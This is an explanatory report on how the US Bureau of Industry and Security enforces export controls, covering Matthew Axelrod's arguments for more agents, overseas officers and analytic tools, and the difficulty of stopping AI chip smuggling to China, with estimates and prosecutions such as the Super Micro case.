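# Matthew Axelrod on the Resources of US Export Enforcement and the Difficulty of Policing AI Chips

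## How the United States enforces export controls, and the post Axelrod held

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may send abroad and who may receive it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on dual-use items, products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Computer chips fall under these controls because they run consumer goods, missiles and the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI). Matthew Axelrod, a former federal prosecutor, led the enforcement side of BIS from December 2021 to January 2025. He has argued that the bureau has far too few agents, overseas officers and analytic tools for its task.

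### What the law lets BIS do

The bureau draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which made its authority over dual-use exports permanent. Under the Act, BIS keeps a list of controlled items, decides when an exporter needs a licence for them, and prohibits shipments that lack a required licence. Its authority also covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country, according to the legal summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip therefore remains subject to American law after it has been sold and shipped abroad. BIS also applies its rules to some goods made in foreign factories that rely on American technology.

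Few federal agencies have as much discretion as BIS. It can change a rule without first publishing a draft for comment, and a company appeals a refused licence to the bureau's own Under Secretary. The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described these freedoms at length in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) and criticised BIS for doing so little with them. But the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review most licence applications, and they sit with Commerce on the committee that approves additions to the Entity List.

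That list names foreign parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them controlled goods needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. A listed company can try to avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. To prevent this, BIS issued a rule in September 2025 extending the restriction to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

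Licensing and enforcement are separate jobs inside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Licensing officers decide in advance whether a sale may go ahead. Export Enforcement, which Axelrod led, deals with goods that leave without permission or end up with someone the licence did not cover. BIS's *Enforcement leadership* lists three offices within Export Enforcement. The Office of Export Enforcement investigates violations and stops illegal shipments. The Office of Enforcement Analysis collects public and government information on the parties to a sale and passes it to licensing officers. The third office enforces separate rules that forbid Americans to join foreign boycotts the United States does not support.

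The 2018 Act also gave Export Enforcement agents the power to inspect a company's books, issue subpoenas, execute warrants, make arrests and run undercover operations.

### Axelrod's career

Axelrod joined the Justice Department in 2003 and spent over thirteen years there in all. He began as a prosecutor in southern Florida, where he tried 19 felony cases before juries and worked on the convictions of two founders of the Cali Cartel, according to his Stanford Law School biography, *Matthew S. Axelrod*. He was principal aide to the Deputy Attorney General from 2015 to 2017, and returned to the department's leadership on Inauguration Day in 2021. The Senate unanimously confirmed him for the BIS post that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Matthew S. Axelrod*. There he led a staff of over 200 and helped to run the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which paired federal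 agents with prosecutors on export cases. He left in January 2025. The next month Gibson Dunn announced, in *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod, Joins Gibson* (2025), that he would co-chair the law firm's new sanctions and export enforcement practice with Adam Smith, a former Treasury sanctions adviser. The practice defends companies under government investigation and advises companies on voluntarily disclosing their own possible violations to BIS. Axelrod's clients thus include the kind of firm that BIS regulates, and tougher enforcement tends to bring such a practice more work. When he was in government, his interest was in getting a larger budget for enforcement.

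### From the sale to the export

When an American company agrees to sell servers full of advanced AI chips to, say, a distributor in Malaysia, the company does the first screening itself. It must work out how the regulations classify the product, whether the buyer is on a restricted list, and whether anything about the order looks wrong. Some prohibitions depend on what the seller knows about the end use, and the regulations define "knowledge" broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A signed promise from the distributor will not protect a seller who has other reasons to think it is false.

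Companies largely decide for themselves how carefully to screen. BIS publishes guidelines for compliance programmes and will review a company's programme on request, but its suggestions are not binding. Bureau officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that voluntary cooperation worked better than a regulation, partly because manufacturers and distributors operate so differently.

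If a sale needs a licence, officials learn from the application, before anything ships, what the product is, who is buying it and what the buyer says it is for. Export Enforcement does not have the staff to study every application closely, so it keeps a watch list of parties whose applications deserve closer study. If a sale needs no licence, no official reviews it in advance.

For most of the relevant period, the Malaysian sale would have been in that second group, unless the distributor had a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS did not begin to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia until 19 November 2026, under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement does not apply if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports.

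Then the servers leave the country. The distributor may install them for a local customer, as it told the seller it would, or it may resell them to a buyer in China. Moving a controlled item to a buyer, use or country for which it was not authorised is known in the trade as diversion. American law requires a licence for the resale too, but smugglers do not apply for one, and the US government is not automatically notified. BIS has to learn of the resale from the seller, other agencies or public records, or by sending someone to check.

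### End-use checks

This visit is called an end-use check. BIS can make one before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see what happened to the goods. Kevin Kurland, Axelrod's deputy, described the procedure to Senate staff in June 2024, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recorded it in some detail.

A BIS enforcement official goes in person to the distributor or end user, and usually this is an export control officer, who lives abroad and covers an assigned region. The official establishes first whether the company is what it claims to be. The next question is whether the goods arrived. If they did, the official tries to find out whether the company used them up or shipped them elsewhere. BIS then records one of three results:

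- *Favourable*: the official detected no violation.
- *Unverified*: BIS could not tell whether a violation had occurred, perhaps because it could not find the company or the company could not account for the goods.
- *Unfavourable*: BIS identified a violation, or the company gave false information.

About 25% of checks end as unverified or unfavourable. This figure is an average over all kinds of controlled goods and counts companies that nobody could locate together with proven violations, so it is not an estimate of how much American technology is diverted. Even when a check is favourable, the official who counted the servers does not know where they will be a month later.

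After an unfavourable check, BIS puts the foreign company on the watch list. After further research, it may refuse a pending licence, add the company to the Unverified List of parties whose good faith it could not confirm, or place it on the Entity List. Agents from the nearest field office in the United States also visit the exporter to find out what it knew about its customer. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents explain what went wrong and tell it to be more careful. A recent amendment to the 2018 Act also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed parties, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

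How often export control officers can carry out checks depends on how much territory they cover. Each officer is responsible for the country of posting and the area around it, which can be very large. The Singapore office, for instance, covers Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page for the post. Besides carrying out checks, officers there act as the American contact point for export rules and work with the host governments.

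BIS sends Sentinel teams to countries outside every officer's region. Each team has two agents, who fly in from the United States for a week and carry out 25 to 30 checks, or five or six every working day, with travel between sites. A team on this schedule can confirm that an office exists and that crates arrived, but it has little time to examine the books closely.

### Penalties

Suppose the check on the Malaysian distributor turns up problems, and agents find that the American seller ignored warning signs. Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges, using evidence that BIS agents have gathered. BIS can also impose an administrative penalty itself, either a fine or a loss of export privileges or both. It does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules, though a knowing violation is likely to bring a larger penalty. The 2018 Act capped the civil fine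 at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $5 million order of servers, the maximum would be $10 million.

The bureau uses its judgement in setting fines. In April 2026 BIS suspended a $1.7 million fine on a Californian company that makes semiconductor tools, in a settlement tied to improvements in its compliance programme. Axelrod, commenting as a lawyer in private practice, said that BIS sometimes sets a high figure to show how serious a violation is, even when it knows the company cannot pay. Gibson Dunn quoted him in *Matt Axelrod Interviewed by Global Investigations Review About Suspension of Penalty* (2026) as saying that "there is a public education aspect to bringing an enforcement action". A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower penalty, which gives BIS another way to learn of sales it missed.

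### The chip controls since October 2022

BIS imposed the controls that now dominate this work on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and computers containing them, equipment for making advanced chips, and items for supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and extended them a year later. BIS reasoned that advanced chips, and the AI systems they power, help a country build new weapons and surveillance tools. Sellers could still apply for a licence to ship such chips to China, but BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, and refusal was almost certain.

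In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they were buying, which closed one obvious way around the controls. It had to restate this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme.

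A larger reversal came on 15 January 2026, when BIS began to consider some sales to China case by case. The change covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, though not the newest generation. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves, and the Chinese customer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The government can therefore check the chips closely before export but relies heavily on the buyer afterwards. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports from third countries to China and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

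The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. The Chinese government had been restricting the imports, and Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

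The November 2026 rule that reached the Malaysian distributor also addressed remote access. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, which inspecting shipments cannot prevent. Exporters now need a licence when they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. That equals about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule.

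The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent to these countries were more likely than normal to be diverted. BIS covers all of these countries except Brazil from its Singapore office.

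## Axelrod's case for more agents, overseas officers and tools, 2021 to 2024

Axelrod described his staff as too small from his first months in office, but he did not at first ask publicly for a bigger one. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he spoke at an online event held by a policy group. According to the machine-generated transcript in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022), he said that Americans had made 32 million dual-use exports the year before, while BIS had 400 people and his side of it had 170. He said his office would therefore have to choose its cases carefully and lean on other agencies, but he did not ask for money.

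Former officials were blunter than Axelrod about the bureau's need for money. On 11 May 2023 Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told a House subcommittee that the bureau needed at least double its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Axelrod testified to the Senate Banking Committee later that month, and his written *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) referred only to "finite resources". When the committee's chairman asked what further investment BIS needed, Thea Kendler, who ran the bureau's licensing side, answered that she supported the President's budget, according to the summary in SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023). Executive branch witnesses usually defend the President's budget rather than ask Congress to exceed it, so his not asking for more is weak evidence that Axelrod was content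 with what he had.

Axelrod asked for more resources on 12 December 2023, when a member of a House subcommittee invited him to. He wanted more agents to investigate cases involving China and Russia, enough analysts to put one in every field office, and better technology, according to *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* in the trade newsletter WTTL. He made his most direct appeal on 12 September 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he asked for analytic tools and more officers abroad, including one in South America. "The trick is funding", he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*. In one of his last speeches in office, on 9 December 2024, he again cited "finite resources", though he also complained that the budget had not kept pace with the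 bureau's powers or the importance of its work.

### The exports-per-agent figure

Axelrod made his best-known comparison in that speech, which BIS published as *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024). He said there were more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021, and Export Enforcement had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones. He did not state the ratio, which is about 213,000 exports per agent per year, or about 850 per working day.

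This figure is too high as a measure of workload, because most dual-use exports are low-risk and need no licence. BIS receives about 40,000 licence applications a year, very few compared with 32 million exports, even allowing for licences that cover several shipments. Nearly 98% of the items on the Commerce Control List that went to China in 2020 also went without a licence, according to a House committee finding quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. The committee took this as a sign of lax rules, but it also means that agents had no particular reason to look at most shipments. They still could not ignore unlicensed goods altogether because, as Axelrod had pointed out in 2022, ordinary components also end up in weapons.

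In another respect the figure is too low, because it counts only goods leaving the United States. It includes a lawful sale of servers to a Malaysian distributor, for example, but not their illegal resale to China.

The figure does support Axelrod's conclusion that BIS could not protect American technology through investigation alone, because any reasonable correction still leaves far more exports than agents can examine. But it does not show how many agents BIS should have. If Congress had doubled the number to 300, each would still have had about 107,000 exports to watch. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, has recommended that BIS draw up a long-term workforce plan to establish what staff and money it needs, and the Commerce Department agreed.

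### Overseas officers

BIS had nine export control officers abroad in February 2022 and 11 by 2024. Money from a 2022 spending law for Ukraine helped pay for the expansion, which included posts in Finland and Taiwan. *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), by Axelrod's deputy, lists two officers each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei. No officer was based in Africa or Latin America. Axelrod said BIS sometimes flew agents from the United States to South America, including Brazil, and that he wanted to station someone there when the budget allowed.

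With this small group and its visiting agents, BIS carried out a record of more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, up from about 1,100 the year before. That was still roughly one check for every 21,000 exports.

About a third of the increase came from a change of policy. BIS already had two officers in China in early 2022, but the Chinese government had not let them make a single check for over two years, so more officers in Beijing would have achieved little on their own. In October 2022 Axelrod set a deadline. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the unchecked company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. BIS then completed more than 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, as Axelrod told the House in a second *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023).

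Elsewhere, money was a tighter limit. BIS officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. BIS had no dedicated budget for the short trips by Sentinel teams, so it paid for them from other funds and reached countries outside its officers' regions only every two to three years.

The subcommittee's staff also compared BIS's checks with chip exports. Four large American chipmakers, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, together exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, and other researchers had identified Armenian companies as suppliers of American chips to Russia. BIS made five checks in Armenia over two fiscal years. It made none in Georgia, where the four companies' exports had also jumped. This comparison supports Axelrod's request better than the exports-per-agent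 figure does, because it identifies places where suspicious trade was growing and BIS made few or no checks.

### Analytic tools

Axelrod argued that software could partly make up for missing staff by saving analysts time every day. BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. When Senate staff tried them in August 2024, they found that the licensing database could search for only one company at a time and that some fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches and combined their spreadsheets by hand. The system for investigators' case files could not search the text inside documents and did not accept Excel files.

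In 2022 BIS employees told researchers at CSIS that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. If that rough estimate held for Axelrod's 40 analysts, they did as much analysis as eight people working on it full time. Reducing the search to 50% of their time would have added as much analysis as hiring 60 more people with the old software. BIS estimated that modernising its systems would cost $100 million, paid at once or over four years.

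### Whether enforcement pays for itself

At CSIS, Axelrod also said his office was "a pretty good return on investment", because it brought more money into the federal treasury than it cost. His main example was a $300 million penalty that BIS imposed in April 2023 on Seagate, a Californian maker of hard disk drives.

In August 2020 BIS had extended its controls to certain foreign-made goods destined for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Two of the three large makers of hard disk drives publicly stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, continued for more than a year, became Huawei's sole supplier, and shipped millions of drives. Axelrod told the Senate that the penalty was more than double Seagate's profit on these sales. Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted a suspended five-year ban on exporting, which BIS could activate if the company broke the agreement.

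The penalty was larger than the bureau's annual budget of $191 million, so the claim holds for 2023. But it was the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed on its own, and the others were far smaller, at $2.77 million for 3D Systems in February 2023 and $5.8 million for a Pennsylvania electronics company in August 2024. BIS would need about 33 fines of $5.8 million to cover one year's budget.

In 2022, Axelrod said that export enforcement had produced $3.6 billion in criminal and administrative penalties over ten years. That averages $360 million a year, well above the bureau's budget. But the total includes cases built with other agencies, whose costs are not in that budget, and he did not say how much of it came from a few very large cases.

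BIS does not keep the money from fines. Axelrod said that it went to the Justice Department's forfeiture fund or the Treasury's general fund, so Congress would still have had to approve funding for each new agent. Revenue is also a poor guide to which work is most useful, since an end-use check that stops a shipment brings in no money.

### How Axelrod rationed effort

Axelrod told the December 2024 conference that each investigation his office chose to open kept it from opening another. To make the most of his limited staff, he set priorities, sought publicity and worked with partners.

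Export Enforcement drew up priority lists of the technologies, users and uses that worried it most, such as quantum computing, foreign militaries and weapons of mass destruction. From October 2023 it judged its managers partly on how closely their offices' work matched the lists. The share of cases that involved at least one priority rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year. Agents probably dropped some minor cases, but the categories were broad, and the appraisals gave managers a reason to count borderline cases as priorities. The percentage also doesn't measure how much illegal trade the cases stopped.

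Axelrod used publicity to try to frighten companies into policing themselves. He gave 18 formal speeches in three years, telling companies that violations would be costly. In October 2024, for instance, he said that the risk of enforcement would keep rising whoever won the presidential election, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Risks to Continue Rising No Matter Election Outcome*. He also changed the incentives for voluntary self-disclosure. In 2021 companies had made about 400 disclosures, of which only three led to an administrative sanction. BIS was spending time on many trivial errors, so it began to settle minor cases quickly. From April 2023 it also treated a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation as grounds for a higher penalty. Significant disclosures rose by nearly 70% over the following 18 months, compared with the 18 months before. The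 threat of a higher penalty is a likely cause, though tighter controls on Russia and China also created more rules that companies could violate.

His most prominent partnership was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which included BIS, the Justice Department, the FBI and other agencies. BIS and the Justice Department announced it on 16 February 2023, according to Axelrod's testimony to the Senate and the House. The published text of his December 2024 speech gives the date as February 2022, apparently by mistake. By December 2024 the strike force worked in 17 places and had brought 25 criminal cases, which Axelrod called a 50% increase on the previous two years. He also arranged with the Treasury for banks to mark reports of suspicious payments that might involve export violations. By the same month, his analysts had read more than 1,400 of these reports and found a use for just over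 160, or about one in nine.

Automation produced the largest numerical gain. BIS had been comparing the foreign parties to licence applications with certain intelligence records by hand, for about 800 applications a year. In October 2024 it introduced a system, built with the National Security Agency, that was designed to screen all of the roughly 40,000 applications it receives each year. The system screened over 7,300 in its first two months, a rate consistent with that goal, and flagged more than 420 for a licensing officer to examine further. It is the kind of tool Axelrod wanted, but it cannot detect smugglers who never apply for a licence.

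### Criticism from Congress

Many House Republicans thought BIS had the wrong priorities and should change them before it got more money. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and two colleagues took this position on 5 December 2023, after Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called for extra funds. Their statement, *McCaul, Stefanik, Gallagher Call On Commerce to Strengthen Export Controls* (2023), named several things BIS could do immediately, such as revoking licences for sales to Huawei, and called them "not a matter of money, but political will". They had a point about these examples, since revoking a licence is a policy decision, but Axelrod wanted agents and analysts to catch people who broke whatever policy was in force.

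Two days later McCaul published the results of a 90-day review. He concluded that BIS approved nearly all applications to send controlled technology to China and too often put business before national security. He also said it did too little about companies such as Seagate, as AJOT reported in *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*. But the review supported Axelrod on staffing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), it found BIS understaffed and short of language skills, and proposed that Congress let BIS charge for licences to help pay for enforcement. A former official told the committee's staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

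In 2024 the White House asked for $223 million for BIS, compared with $191 million in each of the previous two years, as WTTL reported. By September, Congress had not agreed to an increase.

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff published their findings on 18 December 2024, nine days after Axelrod's speech, and agreed with him about funding. The budget for the bureau's core work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, while licence applications had doubled between 2012 and 2023. BIS told the staff it needed about $75 million more a year, plus the $100 million for computers. The White House request would have supplied less than half of that annual increase.

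The staff were much less sympathetic about how BIS had used its existing powers. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. It had not reviewed any of the four large chipmakers since Russia's invasion, although their products kept appearing in Russian weapons and none of their programmes fully met the bureau's own recommendations.

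Besides pointing to the differences between manufacturers and distributors, BIS argued that a voluntary request to a company takes effect sooner than a regulation, which matters when smugglers keep changing their methods. The subcommittee's records gave this some support, since the four chipmakers had responded quickly to specific requests. But the staff thought that such wealthy companies should have taken many of these steps without being asked. They also objected that BIS had become so protective of the companies' goodwill that it worried a congressional request for records might make them less cooperative. The staff proposed compulsory reviews, which independent auditors could carry out, as they do under anti-money-laundering laws. Companies could then bear most of the cost, so a shortage of BIS staff is only a partial excuse for not requiring the reviews.

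The other complaint was about penalties. In January 2024 Axelrod told Reuters that BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing much higher penalties, which he hoped would "get everyone's attention". Eleven months later the subcommittee's staff had seen none that fitted that description. BIS officials replied that enforcement actions take time. Large corporate investigations do occupy agents and analysts for long periods, so the staff shortage may explain some of the delay. The shortage less clearly explains the bureau's record on "knowing" violations. The regulations count awareness of a high probability of a violation as knowledge, but BIS acknowledged that it had never brought a case on that basis.

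## Why AI chips are hard to police, and what the smuggling record shows

Axelrod called semiconductors his office's top priority, but he said little in public about AI chips. At a semiconductor summit in Los Angeles on 8 May 2024, he said that BIS strictly controlled China's access to the most advanced chips and worked with other agencies to catch violations. He gave much more detail about Russia. He said BIS had identified over 600 foreign parties that were still shipping sensitive components there, and had asked American manufacturers and distributors to stop supplying them. He also cited the recent conviction of a Brooklyn resident who had helped to send a quarter of a million dollars' worth of electronics to companies linked to the Russian military.

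He told the summit that government enforcement was "by itself, insufficient" and that the industry had to do more. He had made a similar point to exporters in June 2023, calling industry "the primary line of defense" because goods have often already reached the wrong place by the time BIS acts (*Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Remarks*, 2023). He also discussed cooperation with industry and foreign governments in a podcast interview, but Lawfare's summary of it, *Assistant Secretary Matt Axelrod on Enforcing Export Controls*, contains nothing specific to AI chips.

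Axelrod does not appear to have argued in public that AI chips are hard to police because they are small or sold in such large numbers. Others have made that argument, mostly since he left office. Smuggling also looked like a smaller problem during his tenure. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly limited but would probably grow, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips.

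### Why AI chips are hard to follow

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had studied the problem with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise named two features of the trade that help smugglers. First, American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have few chances to notice or stop a shipment. Second, the designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of these sales can put it in a smuggler's hands.

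For years most of these sales needed no licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution in which shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that looked valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time. The November 2026 rule closed this gap for five countries, but smugglers could switch to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It still has no routine way to find out where a chip is after delivery.

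AI chips are also valuable for their size. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over sales worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimated that those servers held about 80,000 chips, which works out to about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. Buyers in China may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler can make a six-figure profit on a single server.

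The small size of AI chips explains only part of the smuggling record, however. Epoch AI's list of public allegations includes a college student with six older chips and a merchant with 60, but two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the computing power on the list. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Both cases involve whole servers, which are heavy and come from few manufacturers.

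The list may exaggerate the importance of big schemes, since they are more likely to attract investigators. When CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces, it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers had about 1,200 chips on average, and those offering separate cards had about 400. CNAS considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable, but they suggest that separate cards are a real part of the trade. Bulky servers should be easier to police, because BIS can focus on the few companies that make them. That advantage disappears if people inside the manufacturer arrange the diversion, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

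### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China (90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). At the median estimate, smuggled chips would supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected schemes. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this rate, because each detected chip would represent ten diverted chips if the rate were 10%, rather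 than four at 25%. This method gave a median of 530,000.

The second method starts with sellers inside China, where the trade is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It made a similar calculation for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000, with an even wider range. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is still closer to the second method's because both sets include some very high values, which pull an average up.

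CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024 alone. In CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), the range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI compared the three estimates in both units:

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
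| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The units differ because some chips are much faster than others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. An older Nvidia A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as more than two. In Epoch AI's model, the average smuggled chip equaled slightly less than one H100 in 2024 and about 1.7 in 2025, as smugglers moved to newer chips.

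Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its author. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips is the closest match in unit and period. If Tavenner's figure comes from that count, the 450,000 and the 660,000 are the same estimate in different units, so one is not evidence for the other. The rows of the table are not independent either, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers.

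Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, but paperwork alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap in server trade on a known smuggling route.

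These quantities are large compared with the number of inspections. At eight chips to a server, 450,000 chips would fill about 56,000 servers. BIS reported about 1,100 end-use checks of all kinds for fiscal year 2022, or one for every 51 of those servers, though one check can cover a whole warehouse. Super Micro's staff counted 2,107 servers in an audit in August 2025, and 27 audits of that size would cover all 56,000. The difficulty is knowing where to check, because officials must pick out the smugglers' suppliers from a much larger number of honest buyers while also checking every other kind of controlled item. Comparing checks with servers in this way also matches one year of checks with two later years of smuggling, and it assumes that every check is reliable, although prosecutors say the servers counted in the August audit were fakes.

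### The Super Micro case

The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. They say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself, then repackaged many of them and sent them to China. They give a figure for only part of the diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

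Many of these servers left from the United States, where Super Micro had assembled them, so foreign manufacture cannot explain why nobody stopped them. The defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance staff with false documents and thousands of non-working replicas, then set out some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. According to EconoTimes, a recording of these preparations dates from 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, and Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

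The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how the investigation began. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so officials evidently had suspicions earlier. Because the reason for those suspicions is not public, the case cannot show whether an end-use check, a tip or intelligence works best.

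Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to EconoTimes, his plea agreement covers four counts and requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. The plea establishes Sun's own guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove the case against Liaw, and no court has found that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. After the indictment, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis.

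### Other prosecutions

The other cases are much smaller, though the evidence in one is firmer. A company called Hao Global was involved in diverting 1,776 H100s, a figure Epoch AI takes from a plea agreement. Investigators believe the chips reached China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges in Tampa against two Americans and two Chinese nationals. Prosecutors allege that the buyer was a supposed property company that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, prosecutors describe a warehouse where Nvidia's markings were replaced with those of an invented brand.

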